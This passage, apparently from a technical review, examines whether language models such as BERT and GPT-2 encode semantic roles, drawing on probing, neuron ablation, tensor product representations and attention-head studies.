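Researchers can also test a probe on sentences where word meanings point to the wrong answer. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes on BERT and GPT-2 to distinguish subjects from objects. The training set had 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary text. They then tested the probes separately on nouns in expected and unexpected positions, using a separate probe on the fixed word vectors to decide which positions were expected. If that probe classified "onion" as an object, "onion" counted as unexpected whenever it was a subject.

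The probes were accurate for expected nouns even before BERT's first layer, while their accuracy for unexpected nouns rose gradually over the first half of the layers. Most nouns in ordinary text are in expected positions, so the average accuracy over all nouns is high at every layer and hides this rise. These results support the suggestion that shortcuts explain the early gains in edge probing.

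In a second test, the researchers swapped subjects and objects, turning "the chef chopped the onion" into "the onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so only their order can distinguish them. In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy, and the results for GPT-2 were similar. (Automatic swapping produced some odd sentences, such as "A hand raises her girl.")

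The probes could have relied on whether a noun comes early or late in the sentence. To check this, the researchers scrambled the words so that none moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on the scrambled sentences. These did little better than chance on unexpected nouns, so a noun's rough position is not enough to identify its role.

This is good evidence that word order affects the hidden states of nouns in a way that word meanings cannot explain. But the probes identify subjects and objects, and the test doesn't include passives, which would separate subjects and objects from agents and patients, so a model that tracked only grammatical position could do equally well.

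In GPT-2, the causal mask also prevents the subject's hidden state from including information from the verb that follows, so a probe may label "onion" as the subject only because no verb has come before it.

### Reading roles from the summary token

Denning and colleagues needed new sentences for their second experiment because a simple rule was enough to solve the task with those from the first. Two sentences have the same roles if their nouns are in opposite orders and only one contains "by". A classifier could learn this rule without representing agents.

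The new sentences describe giving. They come in 50 sets of 24, or 1,200 in all. Each set uses 12 structures, and each structure has two versions with the agent and recipient swapped. The structures vary in whether they are active or passive, whether the basic pattern has "to" before the recipient, and whether they are simple or cleft (the "it was … who" form). The table shows four of the 12 structures.

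| Structure | The man gives | The woman gives |
|---|---|---|
| Active, simple | The man gave the woman the milk | The woman gave the man the milk |
| Active, cleft | It was the milk that the man gave to the woman | It was the milk that the woman gave to the man |
| Passive, simple | The woman was given the milk by the man | The man was given the milk by the woman |
| Passive, cleft | It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man | It was the man who the milk was given to by the woman |

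Before training a classifier, the researchers compared the cosine similarity of same-role and opposite-role pairs, grouped by how many of the three features differed. The table shows which kind of pair was more similar in the last layer, with the test statistic in brackets (t for the last human result, z for all others).

| Features that differ | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 | Persimmon | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
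| 0 | Opposite (17.05) | Opposite (11.05) | Opposite (6.69) | Opposite (6.58) | Not tested |
| 1 | No difference (1.94) | Same (5.06) | Same (3.52) | Same (4.70) | Same (6.25) |
| 2 | No difference (0.52) | Opposite (2.78) | No difference (0.71) | No difference (0.20) | Same (7.90) |
| 3 | No difference (0.01) | Opposite (4.46) | No difference (0.15) | No difference (0.52) | Same (3.04) |

People rated same-role pairs as more similar in every comparison. Three of the models showed this pattern only when one feature differed, and BERT never showed it.

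The first row is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because its pairs are not well matched. Two different sentences with the same roles and no differing features must both be clefts that emphasise different participants. Opposite-role pairs can have the same structure, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman gave the man the milk". Counting the combinations shows that 12 of the 22 opposite-role pairs in each set have identical structures, while none of the 10 same-role pairs do. Syntax alone could therefore make the opposite-role pairs more similar.

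To test whether a subset of hidden units carried roles, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict whether two sentences had the same roles or opposite ones. Its input was the difference between the hidden states of the two sentences' summary tokens. They trained it on 10 of the 12 structures and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't succeed just by learning how particular structures pair up. They repeated this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures. Each run used 9,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs, excluding pairs with identical structures.

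Many accuracies were significantly above 50%, but most were below 60%. The best result came from layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval of 59.4% to 66.7%. Accuracy in single runs ranged from 32% to 99.5% (64 to 199 correct out of 200). Nearly 35% of the runs were at or below chance.

An accuracy of 32% is too low to be random guessing, so the classifier must have learned a rule that gave mostly wrong answers on the new structures. The researchers see this as a sign that the classifier overfitted to details of its training structures. A signal for the agent that worked across structures should not produce such results. Accuracy in this layer also fell to 54.2% when all three features differed, compared with 62.4–65.8% when fewer did.

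### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Denning and colleagues' 2024 paper reported a significant preference for same-role pairs in BERT when one feature differed (z = 2.42). In the 2025 version, this preference was no longer significant (z = 1.94). Most classifiers in the 2024 version did not perform significantly above chance, except those trained on differences between GPT-2's hidden states. In the 2025 version, many did, though by small margins. Both versions single out layer 5 of GPT-2, so the overall findings for hidden units changed little.

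The human comparison changed more. In the 2024 version, 56.9% of participants rated a same-role pair as more similar than an opposite-role pair, but a coding error had limited the ratings to 12 of the 50 sets. The researchers then recruited a second group of 120 people and used all the sets. The 2025 figure, for pairs that differ in one or two features, is 70.3%. GPT-2's best layer seems to outperform people by the 2024 figure but falls short of them by the 2025 figure. Neither comparison is exact, because the human figures are shares of participants and GPT-2's is a share of sentence pairs.

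### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The edge probe receives the hidden states of the verb and the participant, while Denning and colleagues' classifier receives only the hidden state of a summary token, which is [CLS] in BERT and the full stop in GPT-2. BERT may keep roles in the nouns' hidden states without copying them to [CLS]. GPT-2 doesn't need to collect them at the full stop, because later tokens can attend directly to the nouns and the verb.

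The sentences differ too. Edge probing uses ordinary text, where word meanings and common patterns are often enough to identify the role. In the sentences about giving, each person is the agent exactly as often as the recipient, so memorising words doesn't help. This explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the probes for subjects and objects still worked when the nouns were swapped.

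The classifiers also perform different tasks. The edge probe labels one participant, and the researchers specify which words are the verb and the participant. Denning and colleagues' classifier must classify whether two sentences match, with no indication of who the agent is in either. Its task is harder still because its training data didn't include the test structures, and a linear classifier is poorly suited to same-or-different questions.

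None of these studies varies the factors one at a time, so they cannot show which matters most. A direct test would train a word-level probe to identify the agent in the active sentences about giving, then test it on the passives. If the probe still found the agent, the summary token or the comparison task would be the likely cause of the weak results. If it labeled the subject as the agent instead, that would suggest the high edge-probing scores depend mainly on grammatical position.

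## Do single units stand for roles, or is the information spread over many?

Some groups of feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 respond to agents, and switching them off makes agents harder to read from the model. This is evidence about groups rather than single units, and in a larger version of GPT-2, switching off such groups makes almost no difference. Studies from 2026 instead describe roles as patterns across all the numbers in a hidden state.

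### Why one unit may show nothing

Suppose the hidden state of "lawyer" moves a distance L in some direction when the lawyer changes from patient to agent. If all 768 hidden units share this movement equally, each changes by only

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{768}}\approx 0.036\,L$$

because the squares of the 768 changes have to add up to L².

Every unit also varies for reasons unrelated to roles. Suppose this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently in each unit, and L is 4. One unit then shifts by about 0.14, and a guess based on that unit alone would be right about 53% of the time. Multiplying each unit's value by 0.036, with a plus or minus sign to match the direction of its shift, and adding the results gives a sum that shifts by the full 4. The unrelated variation partly cancels out, so the sum's standard deviation is still 1. A guess based on the sum would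 be right about 98% of the time.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of units, so it can detect a role that is spread over many of them, even if inspecting the units one by one would miss it. Spreading alone therefore cannot explain Denning and colleagues' weak classifier results.

We also have little reason to expect roles to line up with individual hidden units, because the rest of the model reads a hidden state through matrices, which can pick up any direction as easily as a single unit. Feed-forward neurons are a more promising place to look, because the model applies a non-linear function to each one separately.

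### Role information in four small models

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Carla Griffiths and Mirco Musolesi looked for role-selective feed-forward neurons. They trained four models with GPT-2's basic design, ranging from two to eight layers, from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia.

Their test, QA-SRL, replaces role labels with questions. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is the agent, and the answer to "Where did someone take a walk?" is the location. The model reads the question and then the sentence, and a linear probe marks where the answer starts and ends. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the marked answer and the correct one.

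The table compares three versions of each model. In the untrained version, the transformer layers have random weights. In the frozen version, they keep the weights learned from Wikipedia. In the fine-tuned version, the whole model also trains on the questions. The parameter counts leave out the word vectors.

| Model | Parameters | Untrained | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
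| Small | 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| Base | 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| Medium | 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Learning to predict words adds 12 to 19 points here. However, the models were not completely frozen. Griffiths and Musolesi kept training the word vectors along with the probe because the input uses a separator token between question and sentence, and the models had never seen it in that role.

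In a stricter control, the researchers trained only the separator's vector and the probe. The advantage over an untrained model then fell to 3.6 points in Medium and 2.7 in Base, and the two smaller models had no significant advantage. Most of the original gain therefore depended on adjusting the word vectors to the task. They note that one trainable token may be too little for the smaller models. Separate probes on single layers, with no adjustment, scored between 10 and 26.

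### How the researchers chose the neurons

To find role-selective neurons, Griffiths and Musolesi ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how neurons vary together. They kept the patterns that differed significantly between roles and took the five neurons that contributed most to each, up to 20 per layer. The role labels came from a separate, BERT-based program, which scores 86.5 F1 on a standard test and so makes some mistakes.

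Some of these neurons look very specialised. One in the first layer of the Small model has an average activation for agents 40.7 times its average across all roles, but that ratio exaggerates the difference. With around ten roles, a neuron that was never negative could not exceed a ratio of about ten, even if it responded only to agents. The activation function in these models allows slightly negative values, which can bring the overall average close to zero and so inflate the ratio.

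In the Small model, the neurons for agents, locations and manner are mostly in the first two layers, where attention has had little chance to combine information from different words. They may respond to kinds of words, such as nouns for people, more than to roles. The test doesn't include matched sentences with the roles reversed, which could rule this out.

### What happened when they removed them

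The researchers set the weights of the selected neurons to zero in their own four models, fine-tuned each model on the questions and measured its score for the matching role. The table shows the change in F1 points.

| Neurons removed | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
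| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that time neurons matter at every model size, while agent neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones. But they acknowledge that each figure comes from a single training run. The scores are also consistent with a test of only 500 questions, 104 about agents and 41 about times. If so, the drops for time neurons amount to one or two answers each. The gain of 14.4 points would be 15 answers, which is harder to dismiss. However, Medium got almost everything wrong on this test even before the removal, scoring 5.4 across all roles, compared with 65.8 on the full validation set.

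The results for GPT-2 and for Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, are more reliable because the researchers repeated each test with five random seeds and also removed randomly chosen neurons for comparison. This table shows the change in agent F1, with standard deviations.

| Model | Agent neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
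| GPT-2 Medium | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |

In both families, agent neurons matter in the smallest model and hardly at all in the largest. The interference did not reappear, since +0.5 ± 1.5 shows no clear effect in either direction. Size alone cannot explain the pattern, because GPT-2 Small is bigger than the researchers' own Medium model, yet it lost 9.4 points while Medium gained 14.4. Time neurons were also less consistent. GPT-2 Medium lost 3.9 points when they were removed, but GPT-2 Small lost only 0.5.

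Some of these differences may come from the procedure. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the researchers trained a probe on the fixed model and then switched the neurons off without retraining. This tests whether the probe relies on the neurons, while the first procedure tests whether a model can learn the task without them. Neither procedure tests whether GPT-2 relies on these neurons to predict words.

The fading effect could mean that larger models spread agent information over more neurons. It could also mean that the selection method misses the important neurons in larger models, or that other neurons make up for the missing ones. The limit of 20 neurons per layer makes models of different sizes harder to compare, since it allows up to 3.9% of a layer's neurons in Tiny but only 0.65% in Medium. That percentage changes much less between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, so the limit is unlikely to explain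 most of the drop from 9.4 points to 0.8.

Griffiths and Musolesi also switched off whole components, each made up of all the attention heads or all the feed-forward neurons in one layer. In GPT-2 Small, an average of 11.3 of the 24 components accounted for 80% of the total effect on agent F1. If every component mattered equally, it would take about 19 to reach 80%, so the effect is moderately concentrated.

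The number of components needed for 80% rises from 2.3 in Tiny to 21.3 in GPT-2 Medium, which the researchers read as a shift towards more distributed processing. The share of components needed falls from 58% to 44%, which does not support that reading. However, the fall partly results from counting whole components. Rounding up adds about half a component on average, which is an eighth of the total in Tiny and about a hundredth in GPT-2 Medium. With that allowed for, the degree of concentration hardly changes with size.

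### "Causativity neurons" in BERT

Seyffarth, Samih and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit representations of event properties within contextual language models*, looked for units in BERT that show whether a sentence describes one thing causing a change in another. Under their labels, "Kim broke the window" describes such a change but "Kim ate an apple" does not. Causing a change is one of Dowty's agent properties, so they were looking for one part of the agent role.

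They use "neurons" to mean hidden units. They took the [CLS] vector from the initial word vectors and from each of the 12 layers, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 units per sentence. They trained a linear classifier on these units and ranked them by the size of their weights, a method from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). They then retrained the classifier on only the 1,000 highest-ranked units.

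| Sentences | All 9,984 units | Top 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive, five tokens long | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Transitive, varying length | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Transitive and intransitive | 85.3% | 86.5% |

About a tenth of the units is therefore enough, and these units did much better than random ones. Most are in the higher layers, though not the very last. But 1,000 units is more than a whole hidden state contains, so the result does not point to a single causativity unit. It also does not rule out that the other 8,984 units hold copies of the information.

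Much of the accuracy may come from recognising verbs. Most verbs in the data are always causative or never causative, and many verbs in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. The exceptions are verbs such as "open", which is causative in "He opened the pack" but not in "The main console opens". For these verbs, causativity goes with whether the subject is the agent or the patient, so they are the best test of roles. BERT's classifier was right on 89.7% of the causative uses but only 52.6% of the others. It often treated "open" as causative even when nobody in the sentence was doing the opening. (Some of the labels were wrong, which makes all these scores less certain.)

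Seyffarth and colleagues had also fine-tuned BERT to recognise positive and negative opinions, because [CLS] is not designed to summarise a sentence without further training. The units they found therefore belong to the fine-tuned model. They did not switch any of these units off, so they could not test whether BERT uses them.

### Problems with ranking units

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) identified two problems with this kind of study. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT and word properties such as number, gender and tense, covering 156 combinations across nine languages and three layers.

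The first problem is that researchers usually judge a ranking by the accuracy of the same classifier that produced it, so a strong classifier can make a poor ranking look good. When Antverg and Belinkov paired rankings with different classifiers, one classifier sometimes did better with a reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking. One of the classifiers was also memorising words, the weakness that control tasks detect.

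The second problem is that a property may be decodable from units that the model does not use. To test this, the researchers changed the values of the top-ranked units and measured the effect on the model's word predictions. They compared the two classifier-based rankings with a simpler one that only measures how much each unit's average value differs between, say, singular and plural words. The simple ranking was not the best for decoding, but it picked out more of the units that the model used, which overlapped only partly with the decodable ones.

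Number and tense are simpler than semantic roles, so the mismatch may be larger or smaller for roles. But both problems apply to the causativity study, which ranked units with a linear classifier and then evaluated them with another.

### More features than units

Single units can also be hard to interpret because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, two units can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The features then interfere with each other, but this does little harm if usually only one is present. Each unit helps represent several features, so it may respond to agents, past tense and city names without standing for any of them.

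Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate such features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. It is trained to keep most of the numbers at zero for any given input, in the hope that each number will correspond to one recognisable feature.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list several drawbacks of autoencoders: the rebuilt state is never exact, one concept may split into several features, and every model needs its own autoencoder. They also question whether autoencoders are necessary. They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which should continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They looked for the smallest set of components that preserved this preference when they replaced the activity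 of every other component under comparison with its average.

About 200 feed-forward neurons were enough, counting a neuron separately for each token. That is roughly as few as the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier studies had usually examined the output of the feed-forward block, after the model has mixed the neurons back into the hidden state, and sets of units taken from that output had to be about 100 times larger. This supports the idea that individual feed-forward neurons are more meaningful than individual hidden units.

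Agreement depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on who did what to whom, so the result does not show that roles are equally concentrated. But it suggests caution about the finding that agent neurons fade in larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi chose neurons by how they respond, while Arora and colleagues chose them by their estimated effect on the output. GPT-2 Medium could have a small set of neurons that matter for agents, even if they are not the ones that respond most selectively to agents.

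A correct list of neurons may also go out of date as a model trains. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked the neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B that respond most to each of 169 elements of Python. The sets were still changing after two trillion tokens of training, long after performance had levelled off on the 16 elements where Wilam could measure it. For those elements, only 14% of the neurons from an early set were still in the final one, and removing the early set from the final model did not clearly do more harm than removing random neurons. If roles behave the same way, an "agent neuron" in GPT-2 is a feature of the released version that such models need not share.

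### Combining words with roles

A hidden state that represents a whole sentence has to record which word has which role. Adding the vectors for "lawyer" and "author" loses this information, because the sum is the same whether the lawyer saved the author or the author saved the lawyer. Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s, solve this by multiplying each word vector by a role vector before adding.

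For example, let "lawyer" be (1, 2), "author" (3, 1), the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). To bind a word to a role, multiply every number in the word vector by every number in the role vector, which gives a small table of numbers. The sentence is the sum of these tables:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

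To find the agent, multiply the result by an unbinding vector, chosen so that its dot product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. Here that vector is (½, ½):

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1/2\\1/2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the vector for "lawyer". Using (½, −½) instead gives (3, 1), the vector for "author". Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Each of the four numbers in the sentence table depends on both words, so none of them stands for "lawyer" or for "agent".

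The example also shows that a sentence's vector can hold roles perfectly without a single "role direction". If the author saves the lawyer, the table has the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). Subtracting this from the original leaves (0, −4) and (0, 2). If the second person is a doctor with the vector (2, 5), the same swap leaves (0, −2) and (0, −6), which is almost at right angles to the first difference. A linear probe for the agent can succeed on such vectors, but a linear classifier that relies on one direction to separate same-role from opposite-role sentences will perform poorly. This may partly explain the weak classifier results on summary tokens.

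### Replacing hidden states with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether real models store sentences in this way. Their formula is

$$h = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right)+b$$

where the f are word vectors, the r are role vectors and ⊗ is the multiplication above. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the model's hidden states. The researchers choose the set of roles in advance and train the vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the real hidden state. They then use that output in place of the real one to see whether everything still works.

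They first tested the full stop in seven models, including GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2. They trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" from the full stop's hidden state. The network reconstructed every test sentence at all five layers they tried in each model, and did equally well from the formula's output. The roles were subject, verb and object, and any noun could be the subject or the object, so the network could not have guessed the roles from word meanings.

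The result was different for more varied sentences, including passives. A formula that used each word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than one that used grammatical roles. This held even when the separate network had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stop therefore seems to record mainly word order. Working out the agent from that order takes the further step of interpreting "was" and "by".

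The researchers also left some combinations of nouns and roles out of the formula's training, such as particular nouns as subjects. In nearly all the models, the formula still did clearly better than chance on those combinations. This suggests that the models combine words and roles systematically, instead of storing "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated items.

A formula of this kind can also account for the results of other methods. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted one to simple sentences in six models, including ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style model. They used it to calculate the weights of linear probes for the subject, verb and object, and these probes largely matched the accuracy of probes trained in the usual way. They also used it to calculate sparse autoencoders whose features stand for pairs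 such as "actor as subject". If models combine words with roles, an autoencoder feature may represent one such pair rather than the role in general.

### Moving words between roles

To test whether a model uses this structure, McCoy and colleagues edited the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They subtracted the formula's vector for a word in its old position and added its vector for the same word in a new position. For instance, in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject. The edit succeeded if GPT-OSS then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

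GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, with 100 examples of each type. When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time and moving a relative clause worked 95.8%.

Such edits might only change a word's place in the order. To check this, the researchers compared pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places in the word order but between different grammatical positions. Each edit worked at least 94% of the time on the kind of sentence it was made for. On the other kind, edits worked at most 7% of the time when the sentences contained prepositional phrases and 0 to 61% of the time when they contained relative clauses, so the relative-clause edits were less specific.

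The positions in these experiments are grammatical, and every input sentence had an active main clause, so the edits cannot separate agents from subjects. The language edits that changed a word's role also moved descriptions from one participant to another, but did not swap the participants themselves.

Each edit changes every number in a hidden state by a small, specific amount. It also changes the hidden states of later tokens because, in the formula, each token holds information about earlier ones. When the researchers edited only the tokens they were changing, replacing a word still worked almost as well. Moving a word to a new position worked much less often, so GPT-OSS appears to spread structure over many tokens as well as many units.

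## Which attention heads follow semantic roles?

BERT has at least one attention head that follows the agent of a sentence, whether the sentence is active or passive. Denning and colleagues found it in layer 11. Earlier studies had mostly found heads that match grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. A classifier given only the layer 11 head's attention weights was right 79% of the time about whether two sentences had the same roles. The test doesn't work on GPT-2, because the causal mask removes half of the weights it needs, so the evidence on GPT-2's heads is less direct.

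### Heads that follow grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a classifier that needs no training. For every word in a sentence, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with the grammatical links marked in Wall Street Journal articles. Many of these links join nearby words, so they also tested a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

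The table shows four relations that bear on roles. "8-10" means head 10 in layer 8.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | "author" to "saved" | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Subject | "lawyer" to "saved" | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" to "saved" | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Object of a preposition | "by" to "lawyer" | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |

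The head for direct objects is impressive, but the head for subjects, 8-2, is only 13 points better than guessing that the verb is the next word. The labels also put the subjects of passive verbs in a separate category, so we can't tell from the score for head 8-2 whether it follows subjects or agents.

In "the author was saved by the lawyer", head 4-10 links "was" to "saved" and head 9-6 links "by" to "lawyer", the two cues that mark a passive. A later layer could combine these links to identify the lawyer as the agent, though the study did not test this.

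No single head covers all of grammar. The best one linked 34.5% of all words correctly, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. A classifier that combined the weights of all the heads with information about word meanings reached 77%, so BERT's grammatical information is spread over many heads. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that specialize in particular grammatical relations, but none that covers them all, in BERT and in RoBERTa, a later model with the same design and revised training. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) cites five studies that found specialized heads in language models or translation models.

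A head's largest weight on a word may still be small, because much of its attention can go to the separator token, which marks the end of each stretch of text. Clark and colleagues found that this token receives over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. In head 8-10, words that are not nouns attend mostly to it. They suspect that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. In support of this, they estimated that changing the attention to it from layer 5 onwards would have little effect on BERT's predictions. They left out special tokens such as the separator when they picked each head's guess. Comparing a head's weights on two words, such as the agent and the recipient, is therefore more informative than looking at either weight alone.

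### Heads that link verbs to participants

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked directly for heads that match semantic roles. They used example sentences from FrameNet, where annotators had marked the word that evokes a frame and the participants in it. They kept only sentences of at most 12 tokens, to avoid those with several frames. They also required each participant to be at most three tokens long and at least two tokens away from the frame word, because some heads attend to the neighbouring word. This left 473 sentences.

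For each head and sentence, the researchers recorded the largest attention weight between the frame word and a participant, then averaged these maximums over all the sentences. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. A head that spread its attention evenly over 12 tokens and BERT's two special tokens would give each about 0.07. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, the two standout heads both give "he" a high weight when updating "agitated". The paper marks these heads on a heat map but does not identify them by number in the text.

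Kovaleva and colleagues call this limited evidence, and two points support that judgment. They note that both averages are above the 99th percentile, but in any set of 144 heads, one or two must be above it. The measure also gives high scores to heads that concentrate their attention on a few words, whatever those words are.

More importantly, the measure treats all roles alike. A head that linked "sold" equally strongly to the seller, the buyer and the goods would score very well without distinguishing who sold what to whom. The test also doesn't separate roles from grammar, since "he" in the example is the grammatical subject as well.

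The researchers separately looked for heads that link verbs to their subjects. The candidates they found attend to the previous or next word, which in English is often the subject or the verb. They suggest studying languages with freer word order, where the adjacent word would less often be the subject or the verb.

### The head that follows the agent

Denning and colleagues' second experiment can distinguish one role from another, because its sentences about giving come in pairs with the agent and recipient swapped. The researchers looked at four words in each sentence: the two people, the verb and the thing given. In "the man gave the woman the milk", these are "man", "woman", "gave" and "milk". They recorded ten attention weights for each head:

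- four between the verb and the two people, counting both directions
- four between the thing given and the two people
- two between the people themselves.

They left out the weights between the verb and the thing given, because these involve neither the agent nor the recipient.

They then trained a separate classifier for each of the 144 heads. It used the head's ten weights from each of two sentences to predict whether the roles were the same or opposite. As with the hidden units, the test sentences always had structures that were not in the training data.

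Head 5 in layer 11 was the most accurate, at 79% (95% confidence interval 78.4–80.1%). Choosing the best of 144 heads tends to inflate its score a little, but luck cannot explain 79% on 13,200 test pairs. A classifier that identified the agent of each sentence separately, with independent errors, would need to be right on about 88% of sentences to reach this accuracy.

The accuracy also fell only slightly as the two sentences differed more in syntax, from 80.1% when none of the three syntactic features differed to 79.4% with one difference, 79.2% with two and 78.4% with three. By contrast, the best classifier on hidden units did markedly worse when all three differed.

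The researchers compared the head's weights in three ways to find out what it does. The table shows the results, using "the woman was given the milk by the man" as the example.

| Attention from | Pattern | Example | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb | More to the agent than to the recipient | "given" attends more to "man" than to "woman" | t(51.48) = 13.76 |
| The thing given | More to the agent than to the recipient | "milk" attends more to "man" than to "woman" | t(36.48) = 5.18 |
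| The two people | More from recipient to agent than the reverse | "woman" attends more to "man" than "man" does to "woman" | t(35.60) = 7.76 |

All three differences are statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁵). The statistical model let the size of each difference vary across the 12 structures and the 50 sentence sets, so a few structures with very large differences could not have produced these results alone. Denning and colleagues report that the patterns held in most of the structures, regardless of the grammatical positions of the agent and the recipient.

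### Could the head follow something simpler?

The 12 structures make it possible to check some simpler explanations. Suppose the verb always gave more weight to the person mentioned first, and a classifier took that person to be the agent. The classifier would be right for six structures and wrong for the other six. It would then classify a pair of sentences correctly when it had the agent right in both or wrong in both, which happens for 30 of the 66 pairs of structures, or 45%.

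The table gives the same calculation for two other rules. Where a rule favours neither person, it assumes a guess.

| The verb attends most to | Structures favouring the agent | Structures favouring the recipient | Neither | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person mentioned first | 6 | 6 | 0 | 45% |
| The person nearest to the verb | 7 | 4 | 1 | 49% |
| The grammatical subject | 7 | 2 | 3 | 56% |
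| The agent | 12 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

None of the simpler rules comes close to 79%, though the calculation is rough because the real classifiers had ten weights per sentence and could have combined several cues. So the head does seem to respond to something like roles, unlike the heads that Clark and colleagues found.

But the experiment contrasts the agent only with the recipient, so it cannot distinguish a head that favours agents from one that avoids recipients. It also uses only sentences about a transfer, such as giving milk or assigning homework. It is still unknown whether "saved" attends to the lawyer in "the author was saved by the lawyer", though the active and passive sentences from the first experiment would be enough to test this.

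The 2025 version of the study reports that several other heads had high accuracy and that a large number held reliable role information. In the 2024 version, on the structures that human participants rated, head 5 in layer 11 scored 83%, while the other 143 heads averaged 49.79%, almost exactly chance. The information therefore seems to be in a subset of heads.

### Why the same test fails on GPT-2

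In "the woman was given the milk by the man", "man" comes after "given", so GPT-2's causal mask sets the attention weight from "given" to "man" to 0. A head that gave all its attention at "given" to "woman" might look like a head for recipients, but "woman" is the only word for a person that it could attend to.

Five of the ten attention weights that Denning and colleagues used would always be 0 in GPT-2, because its mask blocks attention to later words. Which five depends on the word order, so a classifier could learn a lot about the structure of a sentence from the pattern of zeros alone. The researchers therefore limited this part of their study to BERT, so it also leaves out Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have the same kind of mask.

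The three comparisons that revealed the head's function are mostly impossible in GPT-2. There, the verb's attention to the agent and the recipient can be compared only when both people come before the verb. The table counts the structures that allow each comparison.

| Comparison | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the verb to the agent or the recipient | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| From the thing given to the agent or the recipient | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
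| From recipient to agent, or the reverse | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Only one structure, "it was the woman who the man gave the milk to", allows the first comparison. The comparison excludes all passives because the agent comes last in each of them, and without passives the test cannot separate agents from subjects.

GPT-2 could still represent who gave the milk in the hidden state of "man" at the end of the passive, or in the hidden state of the full stop. The test could be adapted to measure how much the full stop attends to the agent and to the recipient. It could also put a question before the sentence, as *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* does, so that every word in the sentence can draw on the question. That study did not look at single heads, however.

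### Reading meaning relations from attention scores

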